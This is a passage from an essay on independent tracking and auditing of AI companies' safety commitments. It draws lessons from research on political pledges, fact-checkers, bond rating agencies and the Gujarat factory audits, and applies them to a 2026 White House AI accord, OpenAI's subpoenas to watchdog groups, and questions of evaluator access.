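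PolitiFact also rates specific promises rather than the goals behind them. It rated Biden's promise to expand access to affordable housing a "Compromise," although Jacobson and Putterman report that the shortage worsened during his term. This is the right way to rate a promise, as long as readers do not treat the rating as a judgment of housing policy. Similarly, a developer might keep every promise about testing and still release a dangerous model.

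### What political scientists find when they count pledges

Researchers find that governments keep more than half of their promises at least partly, though most people believe that politicians break them. The largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. In the accepted manuscript, which covers slightly fewer, parties in government at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59% (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016). The figure was 86% for British governments, which were all single-party majorities. Parties in coalitions did worse, since their partners could block their pledges. American presidents' parties averaged just over 60%, so Biden's 66% on PolitiFact's meter is fairly ordinary.

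The researchers identified every statement in party manifestos that committed the party to a specific, testable action or outcome. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" does not qualify, despite the firm "we will", because no evidence could establish whether the government had done so. Softer phrases such as "we support" count if the party backs the action unequivocally and someone can test whether it happened. Counting such statements of support is too generous for AI companies, which often support policies that they want governments to impose on everyone. OpenAI's essay on limits for superintelligence would probably count as a pledge, although OpenAI did not promise to do anything.

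Thomson and colleagues tested separately whether coders agreed on what the pledges were and on whether parties had fulfilled them.

| Question | Test | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement a pledge? | Nine researchers read part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto | 74% |
| Did the party fulfil it fully, partially or not at all? | Seven researchers rated 40 pledges from eight countries | 93% |

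The 74% understates agreement because the score for any two researchers is the number of pledges both found, divided by the 99 found by the whole group of nine. Two researchers who found exactly the same 80 pledges would score only 81%. The 93% was easier to reach because the researcher responsible for each country gathered the evidence on its pledges and gave it to the others, so differences in what they searched or found could not cause disagreement. The two scorers of the White House pledges, who agreed on 76% of items, each had to find their own evidence.

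Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that people can agree quite well on a ruling when they have the same promise and the same documents. An AI tracker should therefore put much of its effort into the list of promises and the evidence file, and have two people compile the list independently. Starting from whole documents, as Thomson and colleagues did, is also safer than choosing promises that seem important, because it leaves less room for picking the ones a company has broken.

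Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. The researchers do not explain the gap between public opinion and their findings, but their method suggests some reasons. They count partial fulfilment as success, and a voter who was promised a large tax cut and got a small one may not. They count every pledge equally, so a party can break the one promise that won it the election and still score 80%. They also leave out vague promises, which voters may well remember and feel cheated by.

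Easy promises also raise the average slightly. Of the 8,547 pledges, 755 were promises to keep things as they were, and parties fulfilled 89% of those. Excluding them lowers the rate from 59% to 56%. Such promises could make up a much larger share of an AI company's commitments, because a company can promise to continue whatever it already does.

A high rate of fulfilment does not show that the promises made any difference. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges came true at least partly. Sometimes a governing party had promised the same thing, and sometimes any government would have done it. AI companies would likewise have published some of their model reports for publicity, even without promising to. A tracker could roughly estimate a promise's effect by comparing companies that made it with companies that didn't.

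Thomson and colleagues add that people are often right about whether a party kept a specific promise, even when they distrust parties in general. Readers seem to judge individual cases better than whole reputations, which is a good reason to present a track record promise by promise.

### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

There is no definitive set of correct ratings for political statements, so researchers have mostly tested fact-checkers by comparing them with one another. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's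 *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement and almost exactly the level found in the White House pledge study.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found near-perfect agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checker. They collected 22,349 articles from the two organizations and identified 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for small differences in the ratings, they found only one real conflict.

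Both results can be true, because Lim counted small differences on the scale as disagreement, while Lee and colleagues largely ignored them. The studies also covered different kinds of claims. Snopes became known for checking rumours and hoaxes, which are often plainly false, whereas the Post checks politicians, who tend to say things that are partly true. Both studies found that fact-checkers seldom chose the same claims. If each of the 749 shared claims accounts for one article on each site, about 7% of the articles concerned a claim that both sites had chosen.

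An AI tracker should expect the same pattern. Two honest trackers would probably agree that xAI broke its 50% limit on dishonesty, because the rate was 71.9%. They would agree much less often on whether a thin safety report was a "partial" success. Fewer categories would raise agreement, but partly by hiding real differences, so it is better to keep the middle category and define it in advance.

Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checking is unsound. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, rate predictions before anyone can know whether they will come true, and assume that facts are never open to interpretation. The first objection applies to PolitiFact's truth ratings, which give a compound statement one overall rating, but not to its promise meter, which has three entries for Trump's one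 sentence. The second is also weaker against promises, as long as the tracker waits for the deadline before rating them.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler took some of their examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and so repeated the selection problem they had criticized. Amazeen also argued that agreement among fact-checkers was a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015) answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases.

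Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot rule this out, and the point applies fairly strongly to AI trackers, whose staff often know each other and share a view of the risks. Their rulings are not necessarily wrong, and adding sceptical reviewers, as suggested earlier for the AI Safety Index, would be one way to check them.

Selection is the more serious problem. PolitiFact says it tries to check both parties "without keeping count", and that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements. This is reasonable for a news site, but it means a politician's share of "False" ratings does not measure their honesty. If a tracker's staff investigate only the AI companies they already distrust, its totals will have the same defect.

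### A warning letter to legislators

Even accurate fact-checks might not change how politicians behave. In 2012 a pollster for a presidential candidate said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) tested whether less prominent politicians felt the same way.

Researchers randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner into three groups. The first group received three letters between August and October 2012, before the November election. The letters reminded legislators that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of its worst rating, "Pants on Fire". The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians'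 statements, to test whether people behave better simply because someone is watching. The third group received no letters.

The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so Nyhan and Reifler combined them. They counted the legislators who, between the first letter and election day, received a PolitiFact rating of "Half True" or worse or had their accuracy questioned in the press.

| | Warned about fact-checkers | Not warned |
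|---|---|---|
| Poor PolitiFact rating | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the press | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The letters seem to have cut the rate by about half, but the result depends on only 27 legislators. The warned group made up a third of the sample, so if the letters had no effect, it should have contained about nine of the 27, but it contained five. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time. Nyhan and Reifler's main statistical model gives a stronger result (p = 0.028), but it uses a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it just above the usual 5% threshold. The experiment gives good reason to test such letters again, but it is weak evidence of how well they work.

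It is also unclear what the warned legislators did differently. They got as much press coverage as the others and had as many pages on their websites, so they do not seem to have said less in public. But Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that they may have made fewer specific claims. A legislator who says "crime is out of control" instead of quoting a false statistic is harder to fact-check but no more honest. AI companies could respond to a tracker in the same way, by promising to "take security seriously" instead of promising a particular safeguard. A tracker should therefore count how many testable promises each company makes every year. If breaches and testable promises both fall, the tracker may only have made companies vaguer.

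PolitiFact was operating in all nine states, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder, not the effect of fact-checking itself. The result is encouraging because PolitiFact rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators during those ten or so weeks, so even a small risk may influence people if they are thinking about it. A tracker could send each company's leadership a short letter before a major release, listing the promises that apply to it. This would cost almost nothing and make it hard for the company to say afterwards that it had overlooked a promise.

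The effect might be weaker on the largest developers. Nyhan and Reifler chose state legislators partly because they get so little coverage that one bad story stands out. OpenAI is in the news every day, so it is more like the presidential candidate whose pollster was not worried about fact-checks. A smaller developer trying to win its first large customers may have more to fear from a single ruling.

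### A code for fact-checkers and one large customer

Fact-checkers also need someone to check them. The Poynter Institute's International Fact-Checking Network has a code of principles that covers nonpartisanship, openness about sources, funding and methods, and honest corrections. To become a recognised signatory, an organisation must submit an application with evidence, which an outside assessor reviews, and it must repeat the process to renew its status. The network publishes applications, so anyone can read PolitiFact's, which includes details such as its 14 full-time staff and three paid interns (International Fact-Checking Network, 2020).

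The code has influenced how fact-checkers work. Angie Drobnic Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, credits it in *PolitiFact's fact-checking methodology* with shaping a thorough revision of PolitiFact's published method. But Poynter both owns PolitiFact and runs the network that certifies it, and Holan later became the network's director. Outside assessors reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it. People who track AI companies could adopt a similar code, and it would be more convincing if none of them housed the body that enforced it.

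For years, fact-checkers also had a financial reason to sign. In December 2016 Facebook (now Meta) began working with fact-checkers to review viral posts, and it showed the posts they debunked to fewer people. The programme had reached ten countries by April 2018, and only signatories of the code could join (Poynter, 2018). Meta paid for the work, so an organisation that lost its status under the code could lose a large customer, a much stronger penalty than embarrassment.

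The programme gave fact-checks more effect than they had ever had, but Meta decided what, if anything, to do about a post once PolitiFact had rated its accuracy. Meta also exempted politicians' own posts, so its money paid for checks on viral rumours rather than on the people PolitiFact had been founded to check. A funder can therefore change what a checker works on without interfering in any rating.

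On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The decision shows how much had depended on one company. After the programme ended, fact-checks were as accurate as before, but they no longer reduced a false post's audience on Facebook in the US. In the deterrence model, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stayed the same while the loss, L, fell sharply. The American fact-checkers in the programme also lost the income from it.

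PolitiFact survived and was still rating politicians' statements in autumn 2026. It had other sources of income, including advertising, grants, content partnerships and reader donations, and it discloses any organisation that provides more than 5% of its revenue. Disclosure lets readers see when a fact-checker depends on one customer, but it doesn't replace that customer if it leaves. An AI tracker whose rulings matter only because one government department or cloud provider consults them would be just as dependent, even if it took no money from that organisation.

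### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a system modelled on Community Notes, which the social network X uses. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide everything, so the software looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

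rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates the last four quantities without any data on the raters' politics, choosing the values that best fit all the volunteers' ratings. If people who normally rate alike all like a note and those who usually disagree with them all dislike it, the software attributes the pattern to the note's slant. Only the remaining approval counts as helpfulness, and the note appears to everyone only if its helpfulness passes a threshold.

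A simplified, invented example shows the difference. Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to the other.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp finds it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Smaller camp finds it helpful | 20% | 70% |
| Share of all 1,000 raters | 83% | 70% |
| Average of the two camps | 55% | 70% |

Note A wins a majority vote easily, but Note B does better once both camps count equally, which is roughly what the software achieves.

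Requiring agreement among raters who seldom agree answers Uscinski's worry about shared bias better than anything fact-checkers do, because their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among like-minded people. The system is also hard to capture, since a company would have to win over raters on both sides. But most proposed notes never pass the threshold, and an accurate note on a divisive subject may fail because one camp dislikes it. Notes that do pass often appear after most people have seen the post.

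The delay would matter less to an AI tracker, because a ruling on a safety promise stays useful for years, while a viral post is old in two days. Having no ruling when raters disagree would matter more. Raters who admire OpenAI and raters who distrust it might never have agreed about GPT-5.3-Codex, and a blank entry would have suited the company well. There are also far too few experts to supply thousands of ratings. A tracker could still borrow the idea for the factual part of each entry by asking one reviewer sympathetic to the company and one critical of it to approve the account of what the company promised and did, though neither should be able to block the ruling.

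## Who pays the checker and who can threaten it: bond ratings, factory audits and AI watchdogs

Meta could end its payments to American fact-checkers at will, but the fact-checkers spent most of that money checking other people's posts. Bond rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies and governments they grade pay their fees. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its rating, from AAA down to D for default, indicates how likely the borrower is to repay. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the ratings that investors use.

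### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

John Moody published his first ratings, of railway bonds, in 1909 and sold them to investors in a manual. Investors kept paying for ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies*, gives several possible reasons. Photocopiers let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 frightened investors, so sound companies became more willing to pay for proof that they were sound. Regulators also restricted banks to bonds with good ratings, so issuers needed a rating to sell to them. It is hard to say which reason mattered most.

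Free copying is a worse problem for a tracker of AI companies, which has to publish its rulings to everyone for them to have much effect. Few readers will pay for rulings they can read for free, so the money has to come from donors, governments or the companies themselves.

Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to test whether who pays affects ratings, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise was limited to bonds expected to earn S&P larger fees and bonds with weaker credit quality, where S&P or the issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating.

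The study does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. But if S&P had only been correcting its standards, there would be no obvious reason for the correction to follow the fees.

### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer can also get an inflated rating when every agency is honest. Suppose each agency makes random errors, normally distributed around zero, and the issuer sees every rating but publishes only the highest. The published rating is then too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two agencies, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five.

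Shopping for a favorable rating was difficult with ordinary American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of them whether or not the issuer asked. It was easier with mortgage-backed securities, because the bank that arranged a deal could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. A few banks arranged most of the deals, so an agency that disappointed one bank could lose a lot of later business.

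The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Honest agencies would also have made mistakes, since few people expected house prices to fall so far. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides better evidence of bias. It covers 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts cut into slices of different risk. A leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model supported, and the bundles with the biggest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

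An AI company could shop for an auditor in the same way by commissioning three audits and publishing only the most favorable. A tracker can make this harder by asking companies to announce every audit when they sign the contract, including the auditor's name and the scope of the work. Readers would then notice if a report never appeared.

### Whether competition helps

Competition between rating agencies can make ratings less accurate when the buyers are bond issuers, who would often prefer a high grade to an accurate one. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the growth of Fitch, which gained more market share in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults and tracked the interest rates investors demanded less closely.

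In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this, arguing that Fitch had grown in industries that differed from the others anyway, and that the link between its growth and inflated ratings disappeared once they controlled for those differences. Becker and Milbourn's result is therefore less secure than people who quote it usually suggest.

Competition from Egan-Jones, a small rating agency that charged investors, seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, and found that they became more responsive to the company's credit risk. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so some of the improvement may have another cause. But competition is a plausible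 explanation, because a second rating that the issuer hasn't paid for can embarrass S&P.

For AI companies, this suggests that adding more auditors who compete for the same six or seven clients may do little good. An outside tracker could improve paid audits just by publishing its own rulings on the same promises, even with far less access.

### What Dodd-Frank changed and what it left

Congress responded to the mortgage crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which set up an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine every registered rating agency each year. The Act required rating agencies to keep sales staff out of rating decisions, publish data on how their ratings had performed, and review the past work of any analyst who left for a company they had rated. It also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to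 rely on ratings, and made it easier to sue rating agencies.

The Dodd-Frank Act left bond issuers paying for their own ratings. In May 2010 the Senate had voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken to have a board choose which agency gave each mortgage security or similar product its first rating. The final Act instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and has never adopted such a system.

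The new legal risks may have made the agencies more cautious without making them more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that after the Act corporate bond ratings fell, downgrades became less informative to investors, and agencies gave more false warnings about companies that did not default, which is a higher false-alarm rate in the deterrence model. The economy was also recovering from a crisis, which complicates before-and-after comparisons, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that it did not explain the results. Legislators who want honest AI auditors should be wary of relying only on penalties for missed problems, since an auditor can avoid those penalties by criticising everyone.

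### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required its more polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution several times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the results of testing a different arrangement with the regulator.

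The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, and the fee was higher than plants usually paid.
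- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups. Auditors' readings under the old system clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they caught only about 12% of the plants over the limit.

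Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from how auditors worked and were paid, and cannot just reflect a better group of auditors.

The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could close them and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme cases. An AI auditor's report would have less effect unless a regulator, customer or insurer was ready to act on it.

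The same researchers tested whether more frequent government inspections would do as well. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that extra inspections of randomly chosen plants barely reduced pollution. The regulator's inspectors had already been choosing the plants most likely to be extreme polluters. AI auditors with limited time should likewise concentrate on the most dangerous systems.

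### Why nobody can say which part worked

Plants in the new system were subject to all of its changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus started later, which gives some indication of its effect, but auditors were also gaining experience with the new system by then.

The parts probably also depend on one another. Let V be the future profit an auditor loses by reporting a violation, q the chance that someone discovers a false report of compliance, and S what the auditor loses if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money reports the violation when

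q × S > V

Random assignment and the common pool reduce V, repeat measurements raise q, and the accuracy bonus raises S. In an invented example, S is $20m throughout.

| | Profit lost by honesty, V | Expected cost of a false report, q × S | Auditor reports the violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, q = 10% | $8m | $2m | No |
| Random assignment only | $4m | $2m | No |
| Repeat measurements only, q = 30% | $8m | $6m | No |
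| Both | $4m | $6m | Yes |

Someone who tried either change alone would conclude that it was useless. With other numbers, either change would be enough, and making both would look like a waste of money. A government that copies only the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform therefore has little reason to expect the same result.

Studies of other audits provide some evidence on the separate parts. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had been there before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

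Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work even when their clients still pay them. American law requires a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is encouraging for AI auditing, because inspecting auditors may be politically easier than taking away companies' right to choose them.

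### Auditors under the White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, six companies promised to hire outside auditors of their AI safety work. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Some later accounts name SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in its place.

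The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. Its signatories agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. The table lists these deadlines, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds what a tracker could ask for.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence a tracker could request |
|---|---|---|
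| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's leader, size and starting date |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, and the date and scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, which the company may keep private |
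| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and check the company's compliance | The date of the meeting and the names of the members |

A company can keep the promise about auditors by signing a contract on 31 December, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is even weaker, because a company that only promised to "aim" to hold a meeting can miss the date without clearly breaking its word. A tracker should record whether the meeting took place and mark the promise as untestable.

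The companies hire their own auditors and presumably pay them. The five dated commitments do not require a company to name its auditor or publish the auditor's findings. The board committee is supposed to review the company's compliance, but nobody is assigned to review the auditor. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad and reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding."

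| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bond ratings | Issuer | Issuer | SEC examiners, every year |
| US company accounts | Audit committee of the company's board | Company | PCAOB inspectors |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | Common pool | Engineers who repeat a sample of readings |
| White House accord | Company | Company, presumably | Nobody named |

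On these three points, the accord gives outsiders less protection than the bond market does, and the bond market is itself a poor model. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope may well matter more than payment. Even an honest auditor won't find out whether anyone follows a company's safety procedures if the contract covers only whether they are written down.

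The accord also has defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was only a start. They have a point, because it is easier to press a company for a published report once it has hired an auditor. But minimum standards that the companies write in private could become the definition of a good audit and make later improvements harder.

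### What a more independent audit would need

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's work on preparing for advanced AI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits and develop standards for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he co-wrote, proposes that auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine how the whole company works as well as its models.

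The proposal has four levels of assurance, which show how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is close to the short tests that outside groups already run on new models. The highest would have to satisfy rival governments that suspected each other of cheating on a treaty. Under the accord, by contrast, two companies could both truthfully say they had hired an auditor, even if one auditor had spent a week reading policies and the other had spent six months inside the company. A tracker could improve on this by recording the level of each audit next to the auditor's conclusion.

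Assurance levels cover what auditors see, but not whom they depend on for work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in several industries and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI developers to account without attention to the design of the surrounding institutions. Gujarat's design is the obvious one to try. The six signatories could pay into a common pool, and an outside body could assign the auditors, set the fee and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

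Random assignment would be harder with AI companies than with factories. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure soot the same way, while few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they tend to specialise. Random assignment could send experts on biological weapons to judge network security. A company could also reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen stranger access to its model weights. A better version might let each company reject one or two auditors from a list of qualified candidates. The auditor would then be drawn at random from the rest, and the number of rejections would be made public.

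Tests of an AI model should be easier to repeat than factory audits in Gujarat were, because a second team can run the same questions on a saved copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits. The company would have to keep that copy, and the second team would need to confirm that it was the version the public had used.

The payer should also stop auditors from earning much more from the same client through other work. A firm that charged $1m for an audit and $20m for advice would have a strong reason to protect the advisory work. American law already bars listed companies' financial auditors from selling them many other services.

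### Subpoenas and a watchdog's insurance

A tracker that takes no money from AI companies can still be vulnerable to them. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to The Midas Project and at least six other nonprofits, several of which had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure. At the time, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder turned competitor who wanted to stop the plan.

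Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, said that OpenAI demanded information about the group's funding and about everyone the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. Johnston denied that Musk funded the group. He later said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of the dispute.

OpenAI said it was looking for evidence for the Musk case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that several groups had opposed the restructuring after Musk sued, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. He pointed out that Encode, another recipient, had filed a brief supporting Musk's side.

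The explanation is a reasonable justification for asking about Musk's money, since a company is entitled to know if a rival is paying its critics, and readers of a track record should want to know too. It is a much weaker justification for asking for a list of the journalists and former employees Johnston had talked to, because most of those conversations would reveal nothing about Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

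Nathan Calvin said that Encode's lawyers objected and refused to hand over the documents, and that OpenAI never replied. Recipients have some protection. Federal rules require the sender of a subpoena to avoid unduly burdening the recipient, and a court can cancel or narrow the subpoena. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a state from obtaining a civil rights group's membership list because exposure would have discouraged people from joining. But a small group has to pay a lawyer to make these arguments, and insurers can react to a dispute long before a judge rules on it.

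OpenAI may not have meant to silence anyone, but its actions could still have much the same effect on a tracker. Suppose fear of legal costs leads the careful tracker in the deterrence model to withhold half of its correct and half of its mistaken "broken" rulings against one company. Its hit rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05, which cuts the deterrent from $100m to $50m. A company could achieve that cut by spending a tiny fraction of $50m on legal fees. Other companies would still face the full deterrent, so the record would favour whichever company was quickest to threaten its critics.

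Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, survived an eight-year lawsuit from Suzuki. Suzuki sued in 1996 over a review warning that the Samurai, a small off-road car, rolled over too easily, and the two sides settled in 2004 without any payment or retraction. The magazine took no advertising, bought the products it tested in ordinary shops, and had millions of subscribers to pay for its defence. An AI tracker with five employees has no such income, so it should buy insurance before it publishes its first critical ruling. Several trackers could also share a legal fund, which donors might find easier to support than eight years of one group's court costs.

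A tracker should assume that a court may order it to produce its files. It can publish its donors' names in advance, which answers the legitimate part of a demand like OpenAI's. It should also follow a written policy, from the start, of not keeping the names of confidential sources unless it needs them, because deleting documents after a subpoena arrives is illegal.

### Donors with a stake

The people who care enough about AI safety to fund a tracker often have money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. A sceptical reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the institute's reviewers put Anthropic first on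 merit. The reviewers may well have done so, since the pledge study used a very different method and ranked Anthropic second.

The problem may soon grow. Duball mentions that Anthropic has issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Its employees hold large amounts of stock, and the company has encouraged them to give some of it to charity by matching their donations. Some of the obvious recipients are groups that judge AI companies, and a nonprofit that held donated Anthropic shares would lose money whenever one of its rulings lowered Anthropic's share price.

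Refusing all such money would leave some trackers with none. They could instead sell donated shares at once, disclose each large donor's investments in AI companies, and ask for several years' funding in advance, so that a donor annoyed by one ruling could not cut off the money. Limiting any one donor's share of the budget would also help, because a tracker can keep operating after losing a donor who provides 15% of its income, but probably not one who provides 70%.

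AVERI shows how hard the conflict is to avoid. Fortune reported at AVERI's launch that its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. These donors may want stricter oversight because they know what goes on inside, but many also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants others to audit.

### Access as a favour

Companies can influence a checker without paying it, by giving or refusing early access to a model. An evaluator that gets access learns things nobody else outside the company knows, and it may hesitate to publish a report that would lead the company to refuse it access next time.

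METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The requirement may have served only to protect trade secrets, but METR was right to disclose it, because readers could not otherwise have known that the company being evaluated could have stopped the report.

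The disclosure came late for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than earlier models. Only then did Epoch AI, the research group that had created the set, disclose that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have insisted on more openness. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

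Epoch does not seem to have shielded OpenAI as a result. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure, explaining that OpenAI had probably used a different version and more computing power. But the late disclosure still did damage, because by then many people had stopped trusting the original score.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose a more general solution, in which companies promise not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. They report that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they test without permission, and that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the companies choose who gets in. The promise would not open a company's internal records,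 but it would make outside testing less dependent on the company's goodwill. A tracker could list the promise as a commitment and record any researcher whom a company shut out after making it.

### Moving between trackers and labs

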